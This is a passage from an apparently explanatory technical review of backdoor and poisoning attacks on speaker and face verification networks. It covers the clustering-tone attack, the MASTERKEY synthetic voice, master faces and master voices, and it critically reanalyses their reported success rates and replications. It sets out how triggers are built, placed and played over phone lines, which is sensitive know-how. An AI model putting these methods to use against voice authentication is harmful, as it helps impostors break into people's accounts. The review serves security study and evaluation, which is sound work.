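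A universal trigger is still possible under this limit, and how much the limit matters depends on the threshold. A system with a threshold of 0.3 would accept a trigger with a similarity of 0.32. Speakers' embeddings can also be close together and still be distinguishable. Suppose different speakers have a cosine similarity of 0.6, recordings of the same speaker have 0.95, and the threshold is 0.75. The system would make few errors on normal speech, but a trigger in the average direction would have a similarity of about 0.78 to every speaker and would be accepted. Guo and colleagues' own attack uses a trigger built from the average of many speakers' centroids, and attacks on face verification have also produced a "master key". However, the single-trigger attack doesn't specifically push the network to arrange speakers this way.

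### What happened in the experiments

Zhai and colleagues tested the single-trigger attack on d-vector and x-vector networks, using the TIMIT and VoxCeleb datasets. On TIMIT, it succeeded against 0.0% of enrolled users with either network. On VoxCeleb, it succeeded against 2.5% of users with the x-vector network and 99.5% with the d-vector network.

Three of the four results fit the argument. On TIMIT, the poisoned d-vector network was harder to fool than the clean one, which accepted the attacker's sounds for 2.5% of users. The attack still raised the EER from 4.3% to 7.7%, so the attacker would have made the system noticeably worse without gaining anything.

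The 99.5% is less impressive given that the EER rose from 12.0% to 21.1%. At that EER, the system accepts about one impostor in five and rejects about one genuine user in five. This is consistent with the poisoning having crowded the speakers' embeddings together. The clean d-vector network was already much worse on VoxCeleb than on TIMIT, which may have made it easier to disrupt. But the EER doesn't measure crowding directly, so confirming this explanation would require comparing the cosines between speakers before and after poisoning.

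Poor recording quality can't be the whole explanation, since the x-vector network resisted the attack on the same dataset. The threshold doesn't fully explain the result either, because Zhai and colleagues set it from the error rates. It therefore moves with the scores, and a network that places speakers close together would normally get a higher threshold.

It's also unclear which form of the attack Zhai and colleagues ran. Their description fits both overlaid and stand-alone triggers, and later researchers have interpreted it in different ways. Fortier and colleagues describe earlier triggers, including these, as appended to the end of an utterance or laid over it at a fixed position. Guo and colleagues, who say they follow Zhai's setting, add 15 seconds of trigger to a speaker with 100 seconds of audio, which suggests the triggers were separate recordings.

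The results suggest that the triggers were stand-alone clips, or at least contained long stretches without speech. A very quiet tone laid over correctly labeled speech should hardly affect the EER, but the EER nearly doubled on both datasets with the d-vector network. An overlaid tone would also be unlikely to teach the network to match the tone with 99.5% of users. Contradictory labels on the same sound could explain both results.

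There is less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. Zhao and colleagues also list results for the single-trigger attack, but they took them from Zhai and colleagues. Guo and colleagues say they reproduced the attack on a d-vector network, with a 100% success rate on LibriSpeech and a rise in EER from 7.8% to 23.5%. As on VoxCeleb, the trigger is accepted for every speaker, but the system becomes too inaccurate to use.

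But Guo and colleagues' TIMIT figures match Zhai's to the last decimal, for the clean network and for both attacks, although they used a different threshold and held out a different share of speakers. Their LibriSpeech figures for the clustering attack also equal Zhai and colleagues' figures on VoxCeleb. New experiments would be very unlikely to reproduce all these numbers. The LibriSpeech result for the single trigger may be new, but it deserves little weight as a replication.

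In a separate, smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues added one tone to every speaker's audio and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The tone's embedding was close to speaker 9's and far from the others, and the attack had an extremely low success rate. They attribute this to "uncertain labels", meaning that the same sound has to move toward the centroids of several speakers while those centroids stay apart.

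A softmax loss should have moved the tone to equal similarity with every speaker instead of leaving it beside one. Nothing in the tuple-based loss analysed later in the paper would move the tone away from wherever it landed. A two-dimensional picture can also misrepresent distances in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. Either way, the attacker's tone passes for at most one training speaker.

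Zhao and colleagues provide the best test of the distinction between differences and level, though they don't describe it as one. They used copies of a single utterance by the attacker in the version of their attack that doesn't change the loss function. This is close to a stand-alone trigger with contradictory labels, except that the trigger is speech. It succeeded in 10.2% of cases on TIMIT and 16.2% on VoxCeleb. They suggest that the attack usually failed because the loss pushes apart utterances with different labels, including the attacker's own.

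The extra loss term in their other version falls as the attacker's utterance becomes more similar to each speaker's centroid. Adding this term raised the success rate to 87.8% on TIMIT and 83.1% on VoxCeleb and slightly lowered the EERs, though it may not account for the whole gain because the two versions also insert the attacker's utterances differently. Still, the result suggests that the network could learn to match one sound to nearly every speaker, but that ordinary training didn't lead it to do so.

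### Difficulties that come from sound

A patch on an image stays where the attacker puts it unless someone crops the image. Audio goes through several processing steps before it reaches the network, and each can remove or weaken a trigger.

Wan and colleagues first run voice activity detection, which finds the parts of a recording that contain speech and discards the rest. This step may remove a tone in a pause between words before it reaches the network, and it may discard all of a recording that contains only a tone. The researchers then cut training utterances into random pieces of 140 to 180 frames, or about 1.4 to 1.8 seconds.

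Suppose an attacker hides a 0.22-second click, the length Fortier and colleagues use, at a random point in a five-second recording. A random 1.6-second piece will contain the whole click about 29% of the time. If the click is at the very end, only about 3% of pieces will contain even half of it. The share of training pieces with a usable trigger can therefore be much lower than the share of files the attacker altered. Fortier and colleagues place their clicks at random positions because an outside attacker doesn't control how the developer slices the audio.

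At verification, averaging over time causes a similar problem. Wan and colleagues slide a 160-frame window over the utterance, moving it by half its length each time, and average the embeddings of all the windows. A 6.4-second utterance has seven windows, and a short click will typically fall in two of them. If the backdoor works perfectly, those two windows give exactly the victim's embedding, while the other five give the impostor's. If the impostor's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the victim's, the averaged embedding has a cosine similarity of only about 0.45 to the victim's voiceprint. A trigger that lasts for the whole utterance avoids this problem because it affects every window, but it's easier to hear.

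Many systems subtract a recording's average level in each frequency band to cancel out differences between microphones. This also removes much of a steady tone, because its level is constant, although the tone can still mask speech in its own band.

Noise augmentation can also train a network to ignore triggers. Fortier and colleagues note that their clicks don't occur in the noise collection they used, so the augmentation did not interfere with their attack. If a developer added similar clicks to everyone's speech, with correct labels, the click would become less useful for identifying any particular speaker.

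Finally, the attacker has to play the trigger to the system. A telephone line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. Guo and colleagues prepared 40 tones between 0 and 20,000 hertz to recreate the clustering attack, and if these were evenly spaced, a phone line would carry only about six of them. Their own speech-like trigger also lost much of its effect over the phone, but the call made little difference once they poisoned the training data with a version that had phone-line distortion added.

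Attackers can overcome these obstacles when there is a label to target. In Fortier and colleagues' simplest attack on speaker identification, a click tied to one training speaker succeeded 97.5% of the time. They used a modern network trained on VoxCeleb2 with added noise and echoes, and placed the clicks at random positions. The attack was digital, so it avoided the problem of playback, but it faced most of the other obstacles.

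Backdoors for image classifiers have the same problem with face verification. These systems also compare the embeddings of people who enrolled after training, so a sticker tied to one training label doesn't match a new user's face. Guo and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that researchers have devised backdoor attacks specifically for face verification.

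## The clustering attack: one trigger for each group of similar speakers

A single sound can match a few dozen people with similar voices, but not everyone. Zhai and colleagues therefore divided the training speakers into groups by voice and gave each group its own quiet tone. Anyone who enrols later will probably resemble one of the groups. The attacker doesn't know which one, so they play all the tones in turn and need only one to pass. The published success rates, between 45% and 64%, depend heavily on those repeated attempts.

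### How the attack works

The attacker starts with all the training audio and a speaker network $g$ that nobody has tampered with. For each training speaker $i$, who has $n_i$ utterances, the attacker averages the embeddings:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{m=1}^{n_i} g(x_{im})$$

The attacker then sorts the speakers into $K$ groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts from $K$ provisional centres and assigns each speaker to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its speakers and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This makes the following sum small, though not always as small as possible:

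$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in G_j} \lVert u_i - \mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here $G_j$ is the set of speakers in group $j$ and $\mu_j$ is the group's centre.

The attacker assigns each group a single-frequency tone, which *STEP* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes as equivalent to a fixed sine wave. The attacker adds the tone to some of the audio from every speaker in the group and leaves the speaker labels unchanged. The developer then trains a network on the poisoned dataset without further involvement from the attacker. This network can differ from $g$, because two good speaker networks should mostly agree on which people sound alike.

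Zhai and colleagues attacked d-vector and x-vector networks trained on TIMIT and on 500 speakers from VoxCeleb. They used 20 groups and poisoned 15% of the training data with tones 45 decibels below the loudest speech, or about 1/180 of its peak amplitude. TIMIT's 567 training speakers make groups of about 28 people, and the VoxCeleb groups average at most 25. Each TIMIT speaker has only ten sentences, so 15% is an average of 1.5 sentences per speaker, and the network had to learn each tone from only about 43 examples.

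### Why a group can share a tone

In the single-trigger attack, the same tone occurs with every label, so it does not help the network predict who is talking. In the clustering attack, each tone occurs with only about 28 of the 567 labels.

Suppose a batch has 64 speakers, the size Wan and colleagues used, and three of them belong to the tone's group, with $w = 10$ and $b = -5$ as before. If the tone is equally similar to all 64 centroids, its average loss is 4.16. If its cosine is 0.72 to the three centroids in its group and 0.1 to the other 61, its scores are 2.2 and −4, and its average loss falls to 1.14. The loss still depends only on the differences between scores, but now training can reduce it by moving the tone toward the group.

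The formula for the highest similarity that one sound can have to several speakers shows how close the tone can get. For 28 speakers whose centroids have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the limit is

$$s \le \sqrt{\frac{1 + 27 \times 0.5}{28}} \approx 0.72$$

For all 567 speakers, with a cosine similarity of 0.1 between any two, the limit was 0.32. Most of the improvement comes from choosing people who sound alike, because 28 people picked at random would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, and the limit would rise only to 0.36.

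K-means is well suited to finding groups of speakers that a single tone can match closely. If the averages $u_i$ all have length one, a group of $n_j$ speakers adds $n_j(1 - \lVert\mu_j\rVert^2)$ to the sum that k-means tries to minimise, so groups with longer centres add less per speaker. The length of the centre, $\lVert\mu_j\rVert$, is also the highest average similarity that any one sound can have to the speakers in the group.

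The victim enrols after training, so they aren't in any of these groups. Suppose the tone has reached its best position for the group of 28. A new customer whose voiceprint has a cosine of 0.5 to each member will have a similarity of about 0.69 to the tone, and one with a cosine of 0.3 to each member will have a similarity of about 0.42. A system with a threshold of 0.6 would accept the tone for the first customer and reject it for the second, who is safe unless they are closer to some other group.

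Using more groups would make the people in each group more alike and leave fewer customers far from every group. But each additional group requires another tone, and usually another attempt at verification. The 15% of poisoned data would have to cover more tones, so the network would train on fewer examples of each one. The number of distinguishable tones is also limited, because the d-vector network that Zhao and colleagues used takes 40 frequency bands as input, and two steady tones in the same band would produce nearly identical input.

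### The published results

With the x-vector network, Zhai and colleagues found that at least one of the 20 tones passed for 47.3% of users on TIMIT and 45.0% on VoxCeleb. The attack did better on the d-vector network:

| d-vector network | Users attacked successfully | Users for whom a clean model accepts a tone | EER, clean model | EER, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 63.5% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
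| VoxCeleb | 52.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 13.0% |

The EER rises by one percentage point on each dataset. That is much less damage than the single-trigger attack did, and a developer might not notice it. The attacker supplies the whole training set in this scenario, so the developer would have no clean model for comparison.

The TIMIT figure comes from only 63 enrolled users, because training used the other 567 of the 630 speakers. With so few users, chance in who was selected could move a success rate of 63.5% by about 12 percentage points in either direction. The d-vector and x-vector networks differ by 16 points on TIMIT, which is suggestive but not firm evidence that one design is more vulnerable.

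In three of the four tests, the 20 tones succeeded against at least 45% of users, compared with at most 2.5% for the single-trigger attack. In the fourth, which used the d-vector network on VoxCeleb, the 20 tones had a lower success rate than the single trigger but kept the system usable.

Zhai and colleagues also changed the settings one at a time. Louder tones and a higher poisoning rate both made the attack more successful, but they also make it easier to discover.

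The effect of volume may also depend on their software. Wang and colleagues point out that, unlike many audio systems, the public d-vector code does not adjust each recording to a standard level. Such an adjustment would make a quiet tone in an otherwise silent file much louder, but a tone laid over speech would stay just as faint relative to the speech.

### What 20 attempts are worth

Anyone who may try 20 times has a better chance of getting past a voice check. Suppose 20 strangers each claim to be the same user and speak in their own voices. If the system accepts each of them independently with a probability of 5.3%, the EER of the poisoned TIMIT model, the chance that at least one gets in is

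$$1 - (1 - 0.053)^{20} \approx 66\%$$

With the VoxCeleb model's 13.0% EER, the chance that the system would accept at least one of 20 other people as a given user is about 94%, if their attempts are independent. The tones succeeded against 63.5% and 52.0% of users. On these assumptions, an attacker who poisoned the dataset would have done no better than one who had 20 people try their own voices.

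The assumptions favor the friends in one respect. They treat attempts on the same user as independent, but some voiceprints are easier to match than others. Suppose the system accepts a stranger 10% of the time for half of its users and 0.6% of the time for the rest. The average is still 5.3%, but the chance that at least one of 20 strangers is accepted falls from 66% to about 50%.

The EER that Zhai and colleagues report may also differ from the rate at which the system accepts strangers, because it is an average of the two error rates, and they don't give the false-acceptance rate separately. An average of 5.3% could mean that the system accepts 2% of impostors and rejects 8.6% of genuine users. The chance that it would accept at least one of twenty independent strangers would then be 33%, and the tones would be clearly better.

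On TIMIT, then, either the tones or the strangers could do better. On VoxCeleb it's harder to argue that the tones do better. If attempts were independent, 20 strangers would do no better than the tones only if the false-acceptance rate were at most 3.6%. Since the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates average 13.0%, the system would then have to reject more than 22% of genuine users. Strong dependence between attempts could also bring the strangers' success rate down to the tones' 52%.

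The same 20 tones succeeded against at most 4.0% of users when tested on the clean models, so poisoning did change how the network processes the tones.

A plot by Guo and colleagues suggests how poisoning changed the network. They used a pre-trained speaker network to compute embeddings for 40 tones of different frequencies. Before poisoning, the tones all lay in one cluster, apart from the speakers. This would explain the low rates for the clean models, since playing 20 tones that the network can hardly tell apart amounts to making the same attempt 20 times. After poisoning, each tone lay close to a particular speaker, so the attacker now had many sounds that the network could tell apart.

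The backdoor works in that the network learned to treat meaningless tones like people's voices. But the study's two comparisons, with a clean model and with the single-trigger attack, can't show whether the backdoor gives an attacker more than a varied collection of real voices would. A better control would be to play the same model clean recordings of one typical training speaker from each of the 20 groups. If those recordings passed as often as the tones, poisoning the data would have gained the attacker little.

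Repeating the test at a stricter threshold would also help. If a bank accepted only one impostor in 1,000, at least one of 20 independent strangers would pass for about 2% of users. If the tones still passed for a third of users, the attack would be a serious threat to such a bank. But the geometry suggests they would lose much of their effect. A tone that has to serve a whole group sits between its members, and in the example above its similarity to them can't exceed 0.72. Any higher threshold would stop it, while a genuine user's similarity to their own voiceprint could still be 0.8 or 0.9.

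### When the system limits attempts

Fortier and colleagues call the need for separate attempts unrealistic, noting that the method uses as many as 25 groups, which would require 25 verification attempts on one account. Zhao and colleagues also criticise the need to try every trigger, although in their own evaluation they count an attack as successful if any of several queries passes. Kamel and colleagues mention the extra work at verification as a drawback.

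The effect of a limit on failed attempts depends on how many of the 20 tones would pass for a vulnerable user. If the attack works as designed, usually only the tone of the group that the user most resembles will pass. Suppose a bank locks an account after three failures and the attacker picks three tones at random. The chance that the right tone is among them is 3 in 20, so the success rate falls from 63.5% to about 9.5% on TIMIT, and from 52.0% to 7.8% on VoxCeleb with the d-vector network.

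Neighbouring groups may be similar enough for several tones to match the same user, which would help the attacker. The table shows how this would change the TIMIT result, assuming the same number of tones passes for every vulnerable user.

| Tones that pass for each vulnerable user | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 9.5% | 15.9% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 28.4% | 63.5% |
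| 5 | 15.9% | 38.2% | 51.2% | 63.5% |

All three rows fit the published success rate equally well, so an attacker's chance of getting into a system that allows three attempts could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 40%, or higher if more than five tones pass. Reporting each tone's success rate separately would have narrowed this range.

An attacker could also start with the tones of the largest groups, or use what they know about the victim, instead of choosing at random. Grouping people by voice would probably separate most men from most women. If 10 of the 20 groups consisted of women and the attacker knew that the account holder was a woman, three attempts would succeed about 19% of the time, even with only one matching tone.

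A limit on attempts per account also does less to stop an attacker who will accept any account. If the attacker tried three random tones on each of 10,000 accounts, a success rate of 9.5% per account would open about 950. Trying three strangers' voices on each account instead, each with an independent 5.3% chance of being accepted, would open about 1,500. A bank with error rates this high would have a problem even without a backdoor, and either way it would need to notice a caller who fails on thousands of accounts.

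Playing all the tones in one recording would not get around the limit. Many systems average the embeddings of successive windows, so the matching tone would make up only a twentieth of the average. Suppose the victim's voiceprint has a cosine of 0.72 to the matching tone and 0.1 to each of the other 19, and the tones have a cosine of 0.1 with each other. The averaged embedding would then have a cosine of only about 0.34 to the voiceprint. The combined tones would largely act as a single trigger for the whole population again.

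Guo and colleagues object to the time the attack takes. By their count, an attacker has to play 40 tones of six seconds each, or 240 seconds, compared with three seconds for their own trigger. A bank's phone system is unlikely to accept a caller who plays tones for four minutes. However, their table comparing success rates lists 20 triggers for this attack, which would take 120 seconds. Shorter tones might also work. If 1.6 seconds were enough to fill one of the network's input windows, 20 tones would take 32 seconds. Shortening the tones would not reduce the number of separate attempts, which seems the more serious obstacle.

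Playing the tones through a loudspeaker or over a phone line may be another problem. The success rates are for digital files, and Guo and colleagues list this attack in their overview as working only when the attacker can feed audio directly into the system. The background noise of a call could easily mask a tone 45 decibels below the speech peak.

### Has anyone repeated the results?

Three later papers contain what could look like confirmation of these success rates, but none of them independently measures the same attack.

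Zhao and colleagues state that they took their figures for the clustering attack from the original study. The comparison table by Guo and colleagues has identical decimals, so its figures also seem to be copied, with the VoxCeleb results put under LibriSpeech by mistake.

Their plot of the 40 tones seems to be new. But as they describe the experiment, they gave each speaker a separate tone instead of sharing one among a group, and they used the plot to look at speakers who were in the poisoned data. The plot doesn't show how often the system would accept a shared tone as someone who enrolled later.

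Wang and colleagues came closest to an outside test of the attack. They ran its public code, again with a d-vector network trained on TIMIT, to find out whether their detector could recognise the tones. It recognised nearly all of them, but the paper doesn't report how many users the tones could impersonate. We can't infer that number from the detection rate, because the detector flags inputs whose result stays unusually stable, or changes unusually easily, when the audio is distorted or mixed with other speech. A tone that the system rejected every time could also look unusually stable.

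Only Fortier and colleagues report a negative result. They write that the method did not succeed on large datasets such as VoxCeleb2, but they give no success rate, so it is unclear whether the attack failed completely or only did worse than on TIMIT.

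## One voice that matches every enrolled speaker

In the clustering attack, the attacker must guess which of 20 tones will pass. A universal-voice attack removes the guessing by training the network to match one voice or utterance with everyone who enrols. The idea comes from face verification, and two groups have applied it to speech. Zhao and colleagues changed the training procedure, while Guo and colleagues only added recordings to the training data. Both report that their trigger passes for most users. However, two of the six networks in Guo and colleagues' main test accepted the trigger for more than half of the users before poisoning.

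### The master face

In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) attacked a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Two identical networks each turn one photograph into 1,792 numbers. The system takes the absolute differences between corresponding numbers, and a small decision network turns them into a probability that the photographs show the same person. If the probability is above 0.5, the system accepts the claimed identity.

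The training data consists of pairs of photographs, with the label 1 for the same person and 0 for different people. The attacker takes a small share of the pairs, replaces one photograph in each with a picture of their own face, and sets the label to 1. If $p(X, Y)$ is the probability that the network assigns to "same person", a poisoned pair adds this to the loss:

$$-\log p(X_{\text{attacker}}, Y)$$

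This falls as $p$ rises, no matter who appears in photograph $Y$. The attacker doesn't need the victim's name, because the label "same person" applies equally to people who enrol years later.

The researchers trained on about 8,000 people and tested on two other datasets, LFW (5,749 people) and YTF (1,595 people). Nobody in the test sets appeared in the training set. The three researchers took turns playing the attacker, each with ten photographs for training and three new ones for the test, taken with different cameras and lighting.

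With 1% of the pairs poisoned, a single photograph matched 56% to 79% of the people in LFW. With a clean network, the same photographs matched less than 2% of people. The poisoned networks were nearly as accurate as the clean one on ordinary pairs (93.5% to 94.3%, compared with 94.5%). On YTF, where the paper gives results for one of the three attackers, single photographs matched 68% to 83% of people. The lowest rate on each dataset came from a photograph taken from the side, whereas most of that attacker's training photographs showed the face from the front.

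Three attempts, one with each photograph, succeeded against 84% to 86% of people in LFW and 90% in YTF. The first researcher's three photographs passed for 65%, 77% and 76% of people. If the attempts had been independent, together they would have succeeded against 98% of people, but they succeeded against only 84%, and all three photographs failed against the remaining 16%.

The training software formed more than 20 million pairs, so at a rate of 1%, over 200,000 of them contained one of the ten photographs of the attacker. Someone who only supplies labeled photographs could not produce these pairs. If they filed the attacker's picture under everybody's name, the software would also pair the copy under one name with photographs of other people and label those pairs 0. Guo, Tondi and Barni therefore assume that the attacker runs the training, as a company that trains networks for clients would.

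They also kept the two feature-extracting networks fixed and trained only the decision network. The embedding of the attacker's face therefore stayed the same, and the decision network learned to make an exception for it. Many speaker verification systems have no decision network to train because they compare embeddings by computing a cosine. Against these systems, an attacker who wants one voice to match everyone has to change the embeddings themselves, so the limit on how close one vector can be to many others applies again.

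### Two ways to poison the training of a speaker network

Zhao and colleagues presented their speech version at Interspeech 2022. They trained d-vector networks with the GE2E loss on TIMIT and on 1,000 speakers from VoxCeleb, and inserted an attacker's utterances into some of the training batches. The Inner method is the one that leaves the loss function unchanged. It replaces one utterance from each of several speakers in a batch with one of the attacker's, and the attacker's utterances then count towards those speakers' centroids.

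The Outer method leaves the speakers' own utterances in place, so their centroids stay clean. It adds the attacker's utterances separately, along with a new term in the loss:

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{N} S(x_l, c_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the attacker's utterance paired with speaker $l$, $c_l$ is that speaker's centroid, and $S$ is the scaled similarity from GE2E. With a batch of 64 speakers, $w = 10$ and $b = -5$ again, if the attacker's cosine to every centroid rises from 0 to 0.9, the ordinary loss averaged over contradictory labels stays at 4.16, but the new term falls from 320 to −256. Adding the new term therefore makes training favour high similarity to every speaker.

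Zhao and colleagues also varied which utterances the attacker used. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attacker's utterances | TIMIT, Inner | TIMIT, Outer | VoxCeleb, Inner | VoxCeleb, Outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| selected at random | 36.1% | 91.0% | 22.1% | 74.8% |
| a fixed set | 17.1% | 92.0% | 15.5% | 87.4% |
| copies of one utterance | 10.2% | 87.8% | 16.2% | 83.1% |

The last row is the easiest to interpret. An attack counts as successful if any of several attempts passes, but replaying the same recording produces the same embedding, so extra attempts can't help. A single stranger should pass at a rate close to the EER, which was 4.8% on TIMIT and 14.3% on VoxCeleb for the Outer networks in this row. The attacker's recording passed for 87.8% of users on TIMIT and 83.1% on VoxCeleb, so the backdoor clearly worked.

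The Inner method had little effect. With copies of one utterance, the attacker passed for 16.2% of users on VoxCeleb, about as many as an impostor would have without a backdoor, given the EER of 15.3%. On TIMIT, the attacker passed for 10.2% of users, and the EER was 5.6%.

Random selection gives higher rates for the Inner method, but it also lets the attacker try several different recordings. If there were ten attempts, as the description suggests, ten strangers trying independently would succeed against about 44% of users on TIMIT and 80% on VoxCeleb. This comparison gives no sign that the Inner method helped, though it is somewhat unfair to the attack because ten recordings of one person are less varied than ten strangers. The Outer method's 91.0% on TIMIT is far above the corresponding 38% for ten strangers, but its 74.8% on VoxCeleb is below the corresponding 78%.

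The study doesn't measure how often the attacker's voice passes on a clean network. Its figures for the clean network are identical to those of Zhai and colleagues, who tested tones. The missing measurement hardly matters for the Outer method, because no ordinary voice should match more than 80% of users on its first attempt. It matters more for the Inner method, whose success rates are so low that the attacker's choice of voice could explain them.

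The attack also used the same utterances that the network was trained on, whereas the face experiments used new photographs. The results therefore show that certain recordings by the attacker pass verification, but not that the attacker could call a bank and pass by saying something new.

These figures support the earlier point that a company is safer training its own network on purchased recordings than adopting a finished one. A supplier of recordings could carry out something like the Inner method, which barely worked, but not the Outer method.

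### MASTERKEY's average voice

Guo and colleagues, a different team from the master face researchers, tried to get the same result by poisoning only the data, without changing the developer's training procedure. They looked for a better trigger, starting from the two conflicts described earlier, which arise when the same sound appears under every speaker's label. The first is label uncertainty, where a trigger that starts near one speaker has to move a long way to reach the others. The second is centroid drift, which is worse when the trigger is far from a speaker because it pulls that speaker's centroid further from their real voice.

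Both conflicts are smallest when the trigger is as close as possible to all the centroids at once. If closeness means a small average squared distance, the best position for the trigger's embedding $e_p$ is the mean of the centroids $c_1, \dots, c_T$:

$$e_p = \arg\min_e \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\lVert e - c_j\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} c_j$$

Guo and colleagues use unsquared distances in their formula, which can give a point slightly different from the mean. The direction of the mean also has the highest average cosine to the speakers, as derived earlier.

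The mean is a compromise because the trigger matches no speaker perfectly. Using the mean also reduces the drift in a speaker's centroid only modestly. If trigger recordings make up 15% of the speaker's embeddings, the centroid turns by about 10 degrees when the trigger is at right angles to the speaker's voice, and by about 8 degrees when its cosine to that voice is 0.55. The main benefit seems to be that the trigger starts equally close to many people.

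The attacker doesn't have the developer's network, so they compute the centroids with a substitute network. They then use speech synthesis to turn the mean embedding into about three seconds of audio in a voice that belongs to no real person. The attacker puts copies of this recording under every speaker's label.

The trigger's wording makes little difference. With five different sentences as triggers, the success rate on a d-vector network was at least 98.4%, and the EER stayed between 5.6% and 6.9%. A network poisoned with one sentence also gave high scores to other sentences in the same synthetic voice, with a median similarity of about 0.8, so it had apparently learned the voice rather than the wording. Asking callers to repeat a random sentence would then offer little protection from an attacker who could synthesise it quickly.

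### Results on six networks

The researchers fine-tuned six downloaded networks on data in which the trigger made up 15% of each speaker's audio. They then enrolled 310 people they had kept out of that data. The 16,430 attacked speakers in the paper's abstract are these 310 people counted once for each of 53 poisoned models. An attack succeeded if the trigger's cosine similarity to the enrolled speaker was above 0.75.

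The first three columns of the table give the success rate, and the last three give the EER. "Before" means the downloaded network without fine-tuning. TE2E is the tuple-based loss, and "classifier" is the ordinary loss for identifying the speaker.

| Network | Success before | Success, TE2E | Success, classifier | EER before | EER, TE2E | EER, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4.75% | 5.67% | 10.6% |
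| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 100% | 9.37% | 8.46% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.68% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 6.37% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 7.83% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 72.1% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 16.6% |
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 70.7% | 5.56% | 9.63% | 12.4% |

The attack would be easier to notice in a network trained with the classifier loss. The EER rose for all six networks and more than doubled for d-vector and ECAPA. A developer who had measured the downloaded network's EER beforehand would probably not deploy the new version.

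With the TE2E loss, the EER rose for three networks and fell for the other three. A trigger is unlikely to make a network better at recognising people, so the improvements probably come from fine-tuning on additional speech. The networks in the "before" columns had not been fine-tuned, so the comparison mixes the effects of the trigger and the new clean recordings. Fine-tuning another copy of each network on the same data without the trigger would have separated these effects.

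Lowering the poisoning rate affected the networks very differently. For the d-vector network, the attack's success rate dropped to 0% when the trigger made up less than 9% of the audio or when fewer than 75% of the speakers had any poisoned audio. For ResNet-50 and AERT, the success rates began at about 80% and were still around 40% with only 1% of the audio poisoned.

That 40% is evidence of a very efficient attack only if the poison caused the rise from the rates before fine-tuning, which were 4.68% and 0%. The fine-tuning data was 99% clean, and there was no control with entirely clean data, so clean fine-tuning alone might have let the trigger pass for a similar share of users. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the attack's success rate on VGG-M fell as low as 43% at the reduced poisoning rates, below the 52.2% for the unpoisoned network.

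The d-vector network provides better evidence that the poison had an effect. At low poisoning rates, the trigger's similarity to the enrolled speakers was close to 0, and at 15% the median was close to 1. This rise conflicts with the earlier analysis of contradictory labels, which suggested that ordinary losses would not raise a trigger's similarity to everyone. Centroid drift may explain the rise, since it pulls every speaker's genuine utterances towards the trigger. That effect could well disappear when the share of trigger recordings is too small, but the experiments don't isolate it.

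### Through the air and over the phone

In the over-the-air test, Guo and colleagues played the trigger through a loudspeaker, recorded it on an iPhone 0.2 to 1 metre away, and fed the recordings to four poisoned networks. Success rates were mostly above 80% and changed little with distance. They didn't test longer distances, where the attacker would need a louder and possibly distorted sound that a victim in the same building would notice.

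A phone line removes more of the signal, so the researchers poisoned the training data with a degraded copy of the trigger. To make this copy, they added white noise, removed the frequencies that a phone line doesn't carry, and reduced the resolution to 6 bits. They then called one phone from another, played the undamaged trigger into the calling phone, and gave the received audio to the networks. The call damaged the trigger in roughly the same way as the training copy. The success rate was about 80% on all six networks, though elsewhere in their discussion of the phone test the researchers give an average of "over 60%".

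These tests did not include any bank or voice assistant. The researchers had no verification service connected to a phone line, so they assumed one was at the receiving end. A real service might also reject synthetic speech or background noise before comparing voices.

A rate of 80% would be surprisingly high for a recording sent through a phone call, because even with undamaged files, four of the six networks trained with TE2E accepted the trigger for fewer than 80% of users. The preparation for phone-line distortion may have worked very well, or these networks may accept many sounds at a threshold of 0.75, including damaged ones. The researchers could have checked by sending an ordinary stranger's voice through the same call.

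### Master voices without poisoning

Before fine-tuning, VGG-M accepted the trigger for 52.2% of users and ECAPA for 64.1%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and present it as a further danger, since the trigger can threaten some networks that were never trained on the poisoned data. The success rates after poisoning therefore overstate the effect of the poisoning. For ECAPA with the TE2E loss, the gain was about 16 percentage points. An attacker would probably not spend months getting recordings into a company's training set for that gain, when playing the synthetic voice to the unpoisoned network works almost as well.

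Earlier work tested how well one voice could match many speakers without any poisoning. In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) started from an ordinary recording and changed it step by step to raise its average similarity to a set of speakers. They then tested the result, which they call a master voice, on a different set of people. They worked on men and women separately, and each set had 1,000 speakers.

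A network from the VGG family accepted the master voices as matches for 69% of women and 38% of men on average. Each user had enrolled with ten recordings, and the threshold let in 1% of ordinary impostors. The original recordings had matched 2.4% of women and 0.4% of men. Marras and colleagues don't know why women were so much more vulnerable.

These master voices relied on carefully computed noise and did little better than ordinary voices on networks other than the one the attacker used to make them. Another version, closer to MASTERKEY, adjusted the speaker embedding that controls a voice-cloning program, which changed the voice itself and added no obvious noise. On LibriSpeech, the cloned master voices passed for 38.5% of women on the VGG network they were designed for. On three other networks, they passed for 13% to 30% of women, compared with 4% to 8% for the starting voices.

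Guo and colleagues' trigger is also a synthetic voice designed on one network and played to others, so it isn't surprising that two untouched networks often accepted it. Marras and colleagues suspect that voices are spread unevenly through the embedding space, so that one voice in a crowded region is close to many people. They also found that targeting both sexes together seemed ineffective. The MASTERKEY trigger is an average over all speakers, and Guo and colleagues don't give separate results for men and women. A success rate near one half could mean that the trigger matches most people of one sex and few of the other.

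### What a score of 0.75 means

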